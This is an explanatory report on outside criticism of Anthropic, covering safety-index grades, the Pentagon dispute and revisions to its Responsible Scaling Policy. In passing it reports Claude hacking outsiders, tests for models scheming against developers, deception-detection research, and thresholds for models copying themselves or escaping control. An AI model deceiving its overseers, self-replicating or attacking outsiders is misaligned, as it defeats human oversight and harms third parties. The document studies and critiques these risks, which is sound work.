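# Outside criticism of Anthropic, the AI developer ranked first on safety

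## Anthropic, its strategy and two ways to judge it

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco. It makes Claude, a family of large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can write, code and work through long tasks on a computer. It is a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Its main competitors are OpenAI and Google, and most outside raters rank its safety practice above theirs. Its critics, some of them former allies, dispute how much that ranking means.

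Seven former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in January 2021. Their leaders were the siblings Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, now its president. Several former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some of her sources also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers and policy specialists who worry that advanced AI could end in catastrophe.

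In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had about 50 people and a working chatbot, which it chose not to release. Some employees feared that a success would push other companies to rush out their own chatbots with less testing, according to Singh, in *Anthropic*, and Dario Amodei shared enough of that fear to wait. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic formally introduced Claude the following March, after the race it had hoped not to start had already begun.

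The company's legal form also dates from its early days. In an ordinary American corporation, stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which pursues both profit and a declared public purpose. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

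This safeguard is limited. It gives legal cover to a director who delays a profitable model for safety's sake, but gives members of the public no right to elect, remove or sue a director who does the opposite. Anthropic acknowledged this limit when it announced its remedy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect a majority of its board.

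Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. It was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, Nolan reports, but has since fallen closer to $1 trillion. Investors had valued it at $380 billion in February. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. When it held Claude back in 2022, it had no public stockholders or commitments of that size to consider.

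### The founding argument

*Core views on AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the company's fullest early explanation of why people who fear a technology would build it. Its chief executive, Amodei, restated the case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), shortly before or after the listing. The argument has three steps, each of which depends on the one before it.

**Powerful AI is coming anyway.** In 2019 several of the future founders worked out scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computation and data used to train it. Developers were then increasing the computation used to train their largest models about tenfold a year, and they had plenty of room to continue because training still cost far less than a big scientific project such as the Hubble telescope. Anthropic concluded in 2023 that AI might match people at most intellectual tasks within a decade. It added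 that it might prefer a transition lasting centuries, but had to prepare for the future it expected.

Scaling laws imply that more computation will produce more capability, but not that anyone will keep paying for it. The argument that powerful AI will be built "anyway" therefore also relies on a judgement about rivals. Amodei writes that a sizable number of actors are able to build powerful AI, and he fears that authoritarian states would get there first if democracies stopped.

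**Safety research needs frontier models.** The central technical problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Anthropic gave several reasons why it thought nobody could solve this problem on small models. The most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. Researchers also need to see how a method's results change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing proof will have to come from those models.

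Anthropic acknowledged that safety-minded developers who build frontier models may speed up the arrival of what they fear. Those who hold back, however, may end up studying systems that no longer matter. Anthropic promised to commit soon to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. In September 2023 it published the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, which it rewrote as version 3 in February 2026.

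Research on frontier models requires access to them, but that alone doesn't require leading the field or selling the models to millions of customers. Anthropic's explanation is that frontier models are expensive and commercial success pays for them. It also has another reason for wanting to lead.

**Anthropic argues that a careful company at the frontier can influence everyone else.** It says such a company pushes its rivals to raise their safety standards, an effect it calls the race to the top. Other developers can adopt the safety techniques Anthropic publishes. Public analyses of risk can help governments oversee the industry, and governments listen when a leading developer asks for regulation. Amodei's most concrete example is hiring. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those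 companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei admits that a leading developer has more influence on its rivals but also accelerates the field. He thinks the benefit has outweighed the harm so far, which is among the most disputed claims in the debate.

The three steps still shape the company's plans, but they now apply to a more dangerous subject, recursive self-improvement. This means AI systems building better AI systems, so that each advance helps produce the next. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as making this the core of the business plan because Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. He also found that Anthropic would accept embedded outside evaluators even if its rivals did not, but wanted any further slowing to apply to the whole industry. In November Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and said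 that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following his proposals voluntarily. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

### Relative and absolute adequacy

Suppose every bridge in a town falls short of the building code, but one is clearly the best because its builder used better steel and inspects it more often. Someone who has to cross the river today should use that bridge. An engineer deciding whether it may stay open should measure it against the code, which it does not meet. Both judgements are correct, and neither can replace the other.

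An AI company has relative adequacy if it is safer than the developers that would otherwise lead. It has absolute adequacy if it is safe enough for the danger at hand, whatever its rivals do. A company can have the first without the second. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says roughly that Anthropic may be the best of the alternatives and still fall short of what the situation demands.

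The comparison with bridges fails in one respect, because a strong new AI model may make other developers hurry, while a good new bridge does not make other builders hurry. A fair test of relative adequacy therefore has to account for what rivals would be doing, and how fast, if Anthropic did not exist, as well as how the companies' safety practices compare. Amodei accepts this test. He describes the founding aim as making the total risk from AI lower than it would be without the company.

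That aim is relative, but Anthropic has also committed itself to something closer to an absolute standard. In 2023 it described a range of scenarios for how hard AI safety could be. In the optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already nearly good enough. In the intermediate ones, catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control a system far more capable than people, so nobody should build one, and Anthropic's job would be to gather the evidence and sound the alarm. The company wrote that it should act as though the pessimistic case might be true until it had sufficient evidence against it. In his 2026 essay, Amodei made a similar but shorter pledge that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

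The value of relative adequacy depends heavily on which of these cases holds. A more careful leader could make the difference between success and disaster if careful engineering can solve the problem, but would otherwise reach the same disaster, perhaps a little later.

Others have tried to write down an absolute standard. One such attempt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from AI. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a draft from 2017, proposes criteria for an "operationally adequate" project, including trustworthy command, strong secrecy and a heavy priority on alignment work. MIRI believed in 2017 that no existing project met them all.

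The best-known outside rating, the AI Safety Index, compares Anthropic both with other AI companies and with a fixed standard. In this recurring report from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, outside experts grade companies from A to F. Anthropic has ranked first but has never scored above a C+.

### What the critics want

People who attack Anthropic often want incompatible things from it, and a reply that satisfies one group may confirm the suspicions of another.

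Some critics, including MIRI and the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI, want the race stopped. Nolan reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. One was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the company in September over safety. These critics care little whether Anthropic is safer than its competitors, because a system can be uncontrollable even if a careful company builds it. Better safety reports from Anthropic would therefore not win them over. They disagree with Amodei about whether governments could enforce a stop and whether anyone can make such systems safe at the present pace.

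Others mainly want Anthropic to keep its promises. Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies' conduct, published a list of nine complaints in October 2026, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Several are about Anthropic accelerating AI development, for example through deals for $500 billion of computing power and heavy spending on automating AI research. Calvin also objects that version 3 of the RSP dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally. Another complaint is that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders, a letter it later walked back.

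Amodei replied at length. By Mowshowitz's account, he called the spending ordinary business, defended the change to the RSP as necessary flexibility, and agreed that the company could have handled the letter better. He then gave his own list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or political favour, including support for a Californian AI safety law, strict safeguards against biological weapons, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that the losses were substantial. The decisions are good evidence that the company cares about more than revenue, but they do not fully answer Calvin's complaint, because these sacrifices do not fulfil a different promise.

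Other critics distrust Anthropic's power or its motives for seeking regulation, the most prominent being David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he opposed efforts to label Chinese open models as the product of stolen technology, and said that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition". In September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they were worried, without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, adds that he would rely on product liability, under which injured people sue the maker, rather than require official approval for models. Sacks also thinks the danger is exaggerated, and said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fear was "becoming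 a panic".

A critic can have this kind of distrust without doubting the danger. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for thinking regulation unnecessary, but is just as firm that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. He worries about regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them.

The groups overlap, and people from all of them signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a joint protest published the day before the listing. The groups would still disagree about almost any remedy. When Anthropic shared a draft AI bill with Congress in the autumn, Calvin complained that the bill would make it far too hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Sacks does not want the government to have an approval regime at all.

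## How outside ratings grade Anthropic, and why first place earns a C+

The AI Safety Index has come out four times since December 2024, and Anthropic has finished first every time. A panel graded nine companies for the latest edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

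In American schools, a C+ is a passing but unimpressive grade. Its meaning for an AI company depends on how the panel reached it.

### How the panel works

The institute's staff gather the evidence, and outside experts grade the companies. For the 2026 edition, the staff picked 37 indicators, each a practice or result that they could look up for every company. Examples include whether outsiders get to test a model before its release and how well the company's whistleblowing policy protects employees. The staff sorted the indicators into six domains and collected evidence until 3 June 2026, mostly from the companies' own publications, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey about things that firms rarely disclose. Five of the nine companies replied, including Anthropic.

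Seven reviewers then received the evidence. Most are academics, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. The reviewers gave letter grades in the domains they knew best and could weigh each domain's indicators as they liked. Their grading sheets set absolute standards, so in principle all nine developers could fail.

An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus or minus moves the grade by about 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get an overall score. It publishes the overall score as a number and a letter, but gives only letters for the domains and keeps the individual reviewers' grades confidential.

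Reviewers mostly see what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute admits that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. For example, it cannot assess how much a company spends on protecting its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. A company that documents its safety practices well but follows them carelessly could therefore get a higher grade than it deserves.

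### Anthropic's marks

| Domain | What the panel looks at | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests of current models for dangerous abilities | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents, military use | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | The published policy on catastrophic risk, such as the RSP | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people | D+ | D+ | D |
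| Governance and accountability | Legal structure and treatment of whistleblowers | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | Disclosure, incident reporting, stance on legislation | B+ | B- | B- |
| **Overall** | | **C+ (2.66)** | **C (2.28)** | **C (2.01)** |

These grades come from the scorecard. The text of the full report differs in two places. It gives OpenAI a C+, and it lists the highest grade for existential safety as a C-, though the highest on the scorecard is a D+.

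The institute credits Anthropic with leading five of the six domains. The exception is risk assessment, where OpenAI tested for a broader range of dangers and worked with more outside testers. Anthropic's letter grade is higher than the others' in only four domains, because all three companies have a C+ for risk assessment and OpenAI matches Anthropic's D+ for existential safety. Those two domains deal most directly with whether a model is dangerous and whether anyone could control it. Anthropic's advantage is largest in governance, where it is a full grade ahead of OpenAI.

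Anthropic's six domain grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The two differ because each letter stands for an average of several reviewers' grades, which can fall between two letters, and the scorecard seems to round down. Anthropic's 2.66 appears as a C+ (2.3) even though it is far closer to a B- (2.7). If the domain letters are also rounded down, their average will be lower than the published score. The letter averages for OpenAI (2.10) and Google DeepMind (1.95) are also lower than their published scores.

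Anthropic therefore missed a B- by 0.04 points. Without its D+ in existential safety, its letter grades would average 2.8, and working back from the published score gives about 2.9. Either average would be a B-, so the D+ lowered Anthropic's overall grade from a B- to a C+.

The weighting matters more. Existential safety counts for one sixth of the total, the same as information sharing, though someone who fears that AI could cause human extinction would probably give it more weight. If existential safety counted for half, Anthropic's average grade would fall to about 2.05, a C, but it would still come first, with OpenAI second and Google DeepMind third.

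### The D+ for existential safety

The reviewers found that none of the three leading companies had an explicit strategy for keeping very capable AI under control. Anthropic, one of the three, received a D+. According to the Future of Life Institute, the three scored above the rest only because they had done more research in the field and supported more outside researchers. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards recursive self-improvement at the risk of an irreversible loss of control. One called Anthropic's plan for reducing the danger "sensible but entirely inadequate".

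Part of the disagreement is technical. Anthropic has invested heavily in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, partly in the hope of catching models that deceive people. One reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention", because finding a dangerous tendency does not remove it and a method that catches most problems still misses some. Studying a model's internals also draws attention away from the setting in which people use it.

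Anthropic could fairly reply that detection has to come first, since nobody can fix or withhold a dangerous model without knowing it is dangerous. But finding a problem does little good if the company releases the model anyway, which is one reason the panel objects so strongly to the weakening of Anthropic's pause commitment.

Another reviewer doubted that alignment could be the main safety strategy. The reviewer thought the worst harms so far include suicides, psychosis and cyberattacks, where the model arguably served its user too well by flattering a disturbed person or helping a criminal. This is a good point about present harms but a weaker one about existential safety, where the central fear is that a system will stop serving anyone.

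Russell proposes an absolute standard of adequacy. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025 Edition* (2025), he asked companies to prove that they could hold the annual risk of losing control to one in a hundred million, which he compared to the requirement for nuclear reactors. Instead, he said, they admit that the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three. These figures may not be annual, so the comparison is rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

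The C+ means that seven informed people looked at the company's practices and found them middling. The index does not estimate the risk itself, so the grade does not show whether Anthropic is ten times too dangerous or a million times, or whether Russell is wrong about what is at stake.

### Four editions, much the same score

Anthropic's score rose sharply between the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), and it has hardly changed since.

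| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | B | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | B- | C+ | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | C+ | A- | B- | B |
| Information sharing | D+ | A- | A- | B+ |
| **Overall** | **C (2.13)** | **C+ (2.64)** | **C+ (2.67)** | **C+ (2.66)** |
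| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Some of this movement comes from changes to the index. Between the first two editions, the institute cut the number of indicators from 42 to 33, and Anthropic's grade for information sharing rose from a D+ to an A-. Between the two 2025 editions, it moved the lobbying indicator from governance to information sharing. Anthropic, which reviewers rate well on lobbying, then fell from an A- to a B- in governance. The panel's members have also changed. Small differences between editions therefore mean very little, and even the early rise from C to C+ is hard to credit entirely to Anthropic.

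At least one fall in Anthropic's marks does seem to reflect a change in what the company did. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic as the only company to run human uplift trials for biological risks. These trials compare people who have an AI model's help with people who do not, to see whether the model makes them better at causing harm. A year later the reviewers found that no company had run them for the flagship models in the index, a gap one reviewer called "a big threat vector". Anthropic's mark for risk assessment fell from a B to a C+ between the last two editions, and the missing trials may be part of the reason.

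The score stayed the same while the models changed a lot. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in software, including nearly every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks on them without human guidance, with some runs costing less than $50.

The meaning of a flat score in such a year depends on whether the reviewers' expectations changed. If they asked the same things of Anthropic as before, such as whether it tests its models and publishes the results, then the company is taking about the same care with much more dangerous models, and has become less safe in the sense that matters. But if they expected more of a company with more dangerous models, Anthropic must have improved roughly as fast as their expectations rose. The institute describes its standards as absolute, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that its expectations stayed the same.

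The panel concluded that companies had failed to keep pace with their models' capabilities and were moving backward in several respects. Russell went further in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026 Edition* (2026) and accused companies of planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

Anthropic's mark for safety frameworks rose from a C+ to a B- in the same period in which it rewrote its RSP, although one reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers judged the new version more detailed than any other company's framework. They liked its definitions and risk tiers, the named officer responsible for it, and its provision for outsiders to review the company's compliance and risk reports. They seem to have given these additions more weight than the lost promise, so the B- offers little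 reassurance that Anthropic keeps its word.

Comparisons within an edition are more reliable, because the same panel grades every company on the same indicators. Anthropic is still clearly ahead, but its lead over the runner-up has shrunk from 0.58 points in 2024 and 0.54 in July 2025 to 0.36 in December 2025 and 0.38 in July 2026.

### What the reviewers praised and what they asked for

In the 2026 edition, reviewers praised Anthropic as the only company to publish both its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) and a full description of how its models should behave. They also commended its tests of whether a model can do AI research by itself or scheme against its developers. They thought Anthropic was strong at elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do, for instance by testing a version that never refuses a request. When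 elicitation is poor, a model may fail these tests and still be dangerous.

They made four recommendations to the company:

- Reverse the weakening of the pause commitment in version 3 of the RSP, and so restore the credibility of its promises.
- Replace qualitative thresholds with numerical ones that are tied to particular risks.
- Treat prevention as seriously as interpretability and detection.
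- Establish stronger safeguards for military use of its models.

The panel had already asked for numerical thresholds in December 2025. A threshold is the point at which a model counts as dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards. If a company defines it in words, such as "significant help" to someone building a weapon, the company also decides what counts as significant, often shortly before it hopes to release a product. A number would let outsiders check that decision. But the science of testing models is young, and a precise threshold on a poor test could give false comfort. That is a better reason to publish the uncertainty along with the number than to have no number.

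Anthropic has acted on at least one earlier request. In July 2025 the panel asked it to publish its full whistleblowing policy, and by December the company had promised to do so. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies of the nine with a published policy. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute's work was already influencing discussions inside the companies. The whistleblowing policy fits that claim, although publishing a policy is a much smaller concession than restoring a promise to stop work.

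### The Pentagon dispute and the Minab strike

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic was early to take on national security work, but it still refused to allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

In February 2026, Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand for unrestricted use of its models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would respect the two red lines, but the government would accept no restrictions. Anthropic lost the contract, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government regards as a possible danger to its systems. The company went to court.

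On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that on 13 October the company asked for a rehearing. The ruling still stood in mid-November. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

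This episode is one of the strongest points in Anthropic's favour. The company gave up a contract and accepted a fight with its own government over limits it could have quietly dropped. The reviewers credited it with "good hard red lines" on matters such as domestic surveillance, but criticised its "questionable military engagements".

They had in mind, among other things, a reported link between the company's AI and a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran. The strike killed around 120 children on the first day of the American war against Iran. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) credits the Washington Post with first reporting the link. Neither Krishan's account nor the index establishes whether or how Claude contributed to the choice of target.

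Bloomberg put the question to Dario Amodei in June. He conceded he did not know how the military had used the system, but added such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had kept the final decision. The reviewers did not see his answer because it came a week after the institute finished collecting evidence.

The answer describes Anthropic's policy correctly. The red lines forbid a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, but they allow a model to help an officer who then decides. The Pentagon dispute and the Minab strike therefore concern different things, and Anthropic's refusal in February would not have prevented the use that the reports describe. Sabina Nong, who led evidence gathering for the index, told Krishan that the flaw in the policy is that it restricts kinds of use but doesn't address outcomes. She said that even if Claude had made a mistake in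 Minab, the mistake would not have crossed a red line.

Rules about use have some merit. A supplier and its customer can agree in advance what a system is for, even though the supplier cannot promise that nobody will make a terrible error in a war. But such rules do little good unless someone can check that the customer obeys them. Amodei did not know how the military had used the system, so his confidence that a human had made the decision must have come from something other than his own knowledge of the case.

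Anthropic may not be free to fix this. The panel wants stronger safeguards for military use, which would probably require the company to know more about what its customer does and have more power to interfere. The appeals court has just accepted that the company's power over its models is a security risk. If Anthropic followed the panel's advice, it might end up with no military customers. Tegmark might not mind, since he complained to Krishan that all these companies used to say they would not make AI for killing people, then dropped the promise one after another.

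The affair can only have had a limited effect on the grade. Military use is one of nine indicators under current harms, and Anthropic's mark for that domain rose in the 2026 edition, when the institute added the indicator. But the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only in Anthropic's case, although xAI has committed to military AI "without ideological constraints". Anthropic seems to have attracted more scrutiny here because it started early and claims to have limits.

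### The raters' own views, and a second rating

As Axios points out, the Future of Life Institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of its reviewers share its fears. A panel that thought such risks remote would surely have graded existential safety less harshly. Mistral, which came last, complained that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights for customers to adapt.

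These leanings probably affect the grades more than the ranking, but they may help Anthropic in one respect. One indicator measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, which Anthropic's often do. Another records whether the company completed the institute's survey. Neither action makes a model safer, although the survey gives outsiders information they would otherwise lack.

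SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, offers a partial check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established practice in dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 100%, where 25% means the framework addresses it only partially and 50% means it addresses it moderately. Firm commitments earn more than phrases such as "we may consider".

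| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Median of 12 companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 26% | 32% | 22% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 21% | 28% | 21% | 17% |
| Risk treatment | 41% | 38% | 27% | 21% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 12% | 20% |
| **Overall** | **34%** | **33%** | **20%** | **18%** |

Anthropic is first again, by one percentage point. Its lead comes from governance, where it was the only company to describe in detail a role resembling an executive risk officer. OpenAI scores higher on identifying and analysing risks, and Meta also beats Anthropic on analysis, with 27%. The analysis score covers how much risk a company will accept and what evidence would make it act. The Future of Life Institute's panel is asking for something similar when it calls for numerical thresholds.

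The two ratings are less independent than they look. The institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for the domain on safety frameworks, though the institute's own reviewers did the grading. When both raters find Anthropic's thresholds vague, they are relying partly on the same evidence.

SaferAI's method also has a narrower aim. Stelling and colleagues rated each framework as written, without checking whether the company follows it or whether its procedures are any good, so a company that made excellent promises and broke them would still score well. This explains some odd results lower in the ranking, where Meta comes slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, the reverse of their order in the AI Safety Index. Anthropic's figures are also out of date. Its 34% is for version 2.2 of the RSP, from May 2025, which Anthropic has since replaced. SaferAI updated its ratings in July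 2026, after Anthropic had rewritten the policy.

Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion from the twelve frameworks would score 54%, 20 points more than Anthropic's 34%. They call their benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural in a young field, since aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their methods, often by learning from accidents. The field's youth may excuse the gap between 54% and 100%, but it does not explain Anthropic's 20-point shortfall, because AI companies, including Anthropic, had already put all the commitments behind the 54% in writing.

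## The Responsible Scaling Policy and the loss of its pause commitment

SaferAI scores a safety framework as written, and Anthropic has revised its own eight times since September 2023. Most of the changes were small, but in February 2026 the company removed its pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards were not ready.

### How the 2023 policy worked

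METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, promoted the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* describes a policy in which a developer states how capable a model it can handle with its current protections, and when going further would be too dangerous. METR thought wide adoption would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

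Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea and later led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic, explains the original purpose in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Publicly calling a model unsafe without certain protections was meant to make a company work hard to have them ready, if only to avoid embarrassment. Once several companies used the same protections, lawmakers would find it easier to require them. He writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal.

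Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy. Anthropic (2023) modelled it loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow, under which more dangerous germs require stricter precautions. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) matched a degree of capability with a set of safeguards. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or if it showed early signs of being able to survive and copy itself without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophic" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

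If tests showed a new model approaching the ASL-3 threshold for biological weapons, Anthropic had to stop training it unless its weights were so secure that criminals were unlikely to steal them and governments could do so only at significant expense. Anthropic could continue training while protections against misuse were missing, but it could not release the model until those were in place and thorough expert testing had found no risk of catastrophe.

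Anthropic set out this consequence in bold type on the second page and said it expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints". It left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define the tests for it before training an ASL-3 model, so that there would always be another threshold ahead.

Anthropic also said in a footnote to the policy that it would judge a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI. It rejected the argument that a catastrophic risk from rivals' models would make it acceptable for its own models to pose one too, but later adopted much of that reasoning.

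### The escape clause

The 2023 promise had an exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, and AI would help to stop it. Williams and Freund quote the exception in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), their analysis for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. *Responsible Scaling*, by the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treated the exception as narrow. Ordinary competition from OpenAI or Google would not have qualified.

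In October 2024, version 2 of the policy made the exception much wider. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), gives the other conditions. The rival had to pose a serious risk to the world, and Anthropic's justification would be that its own models added little to that risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including from its own systems, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

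The 2023 exception allowed a kind of self-defence against someone about to cause a disaster. The 2024 exception relied on marginal risk, the risk that one developer adds beyond what other developers' models already create, so an ordinary competitor with weak safeguards could trigger it. From then on, under this clause, Anthropic's promise to pause depended partly on how careful its rivals were.

Anthropic did little to draw attention to the wider exception. The changelog in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still lists the eleven changes in version 2 that the company considered most notable, and the exception is not among them. Version 2.0 (2024) opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

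### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

Version 2 also replaced many fixed rules with judgements. In 2023 Anthropic specified its tests in advance, repeated them every three months and required a sixfold safety margin between the model it tested and the dangerous threshold. From October 2024 it instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, with no fixed margin. It had up to six months between full assessments, or less if a model improved quickly. Early signs of self-copying, which had previously triggered ASL-3, now led to more testing.

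SaferAI responded by cutting Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5. It mainly objected that the company had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards, set in advance, with qualitative descriptions. Anthropic argued that its best tests changed too often to fix in advance, that nobody could yet predict the right margin, and that the three-month deadline had forced staff to hurry when they could have been improving their methods.

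Both sides have a point, as in the dispute over numerical thresholds. But under version 2, an argument only had to convince Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy.

Anthropic also admitted some lapses that month, listed in its log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and run tests in one domain that were not designed to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk at most, which seems plausible for the three-day delay. But it dealt with the deadline and margin lapses by relaxing the rules.

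In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level before building models that needed the level below. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not develop in distinct levels, and promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. ASL-3 took effect two months later, while the next level was still largely undefined.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the same month it activated the standard. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), dated 14 May, removed protection against "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone who has or can request access to the systems that process model weights. The standard no longer covered theft by the employees best placed to carry it out. Anthropic reasoned that many would-be bomb-makers or poisoners are more likely to get help by tricking a released model than through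 a stolen one, and that few employees could manage a theft anyway. This argument is reasonable for amateurs, but it is less reassuring because Anthropic made it just as it had to meet the standard.

The policy still contained the pause commitment. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place. It could use substitutes that were quicker to put in place if they gave the same assurance, and it expected that it would rarely need anything stronger. If no substitute was good enough, it would withdraw the model or even delete its weights. When Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

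### What changed in version 3

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do and, separately, those it thinks the whole industry would have to adopt to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally.

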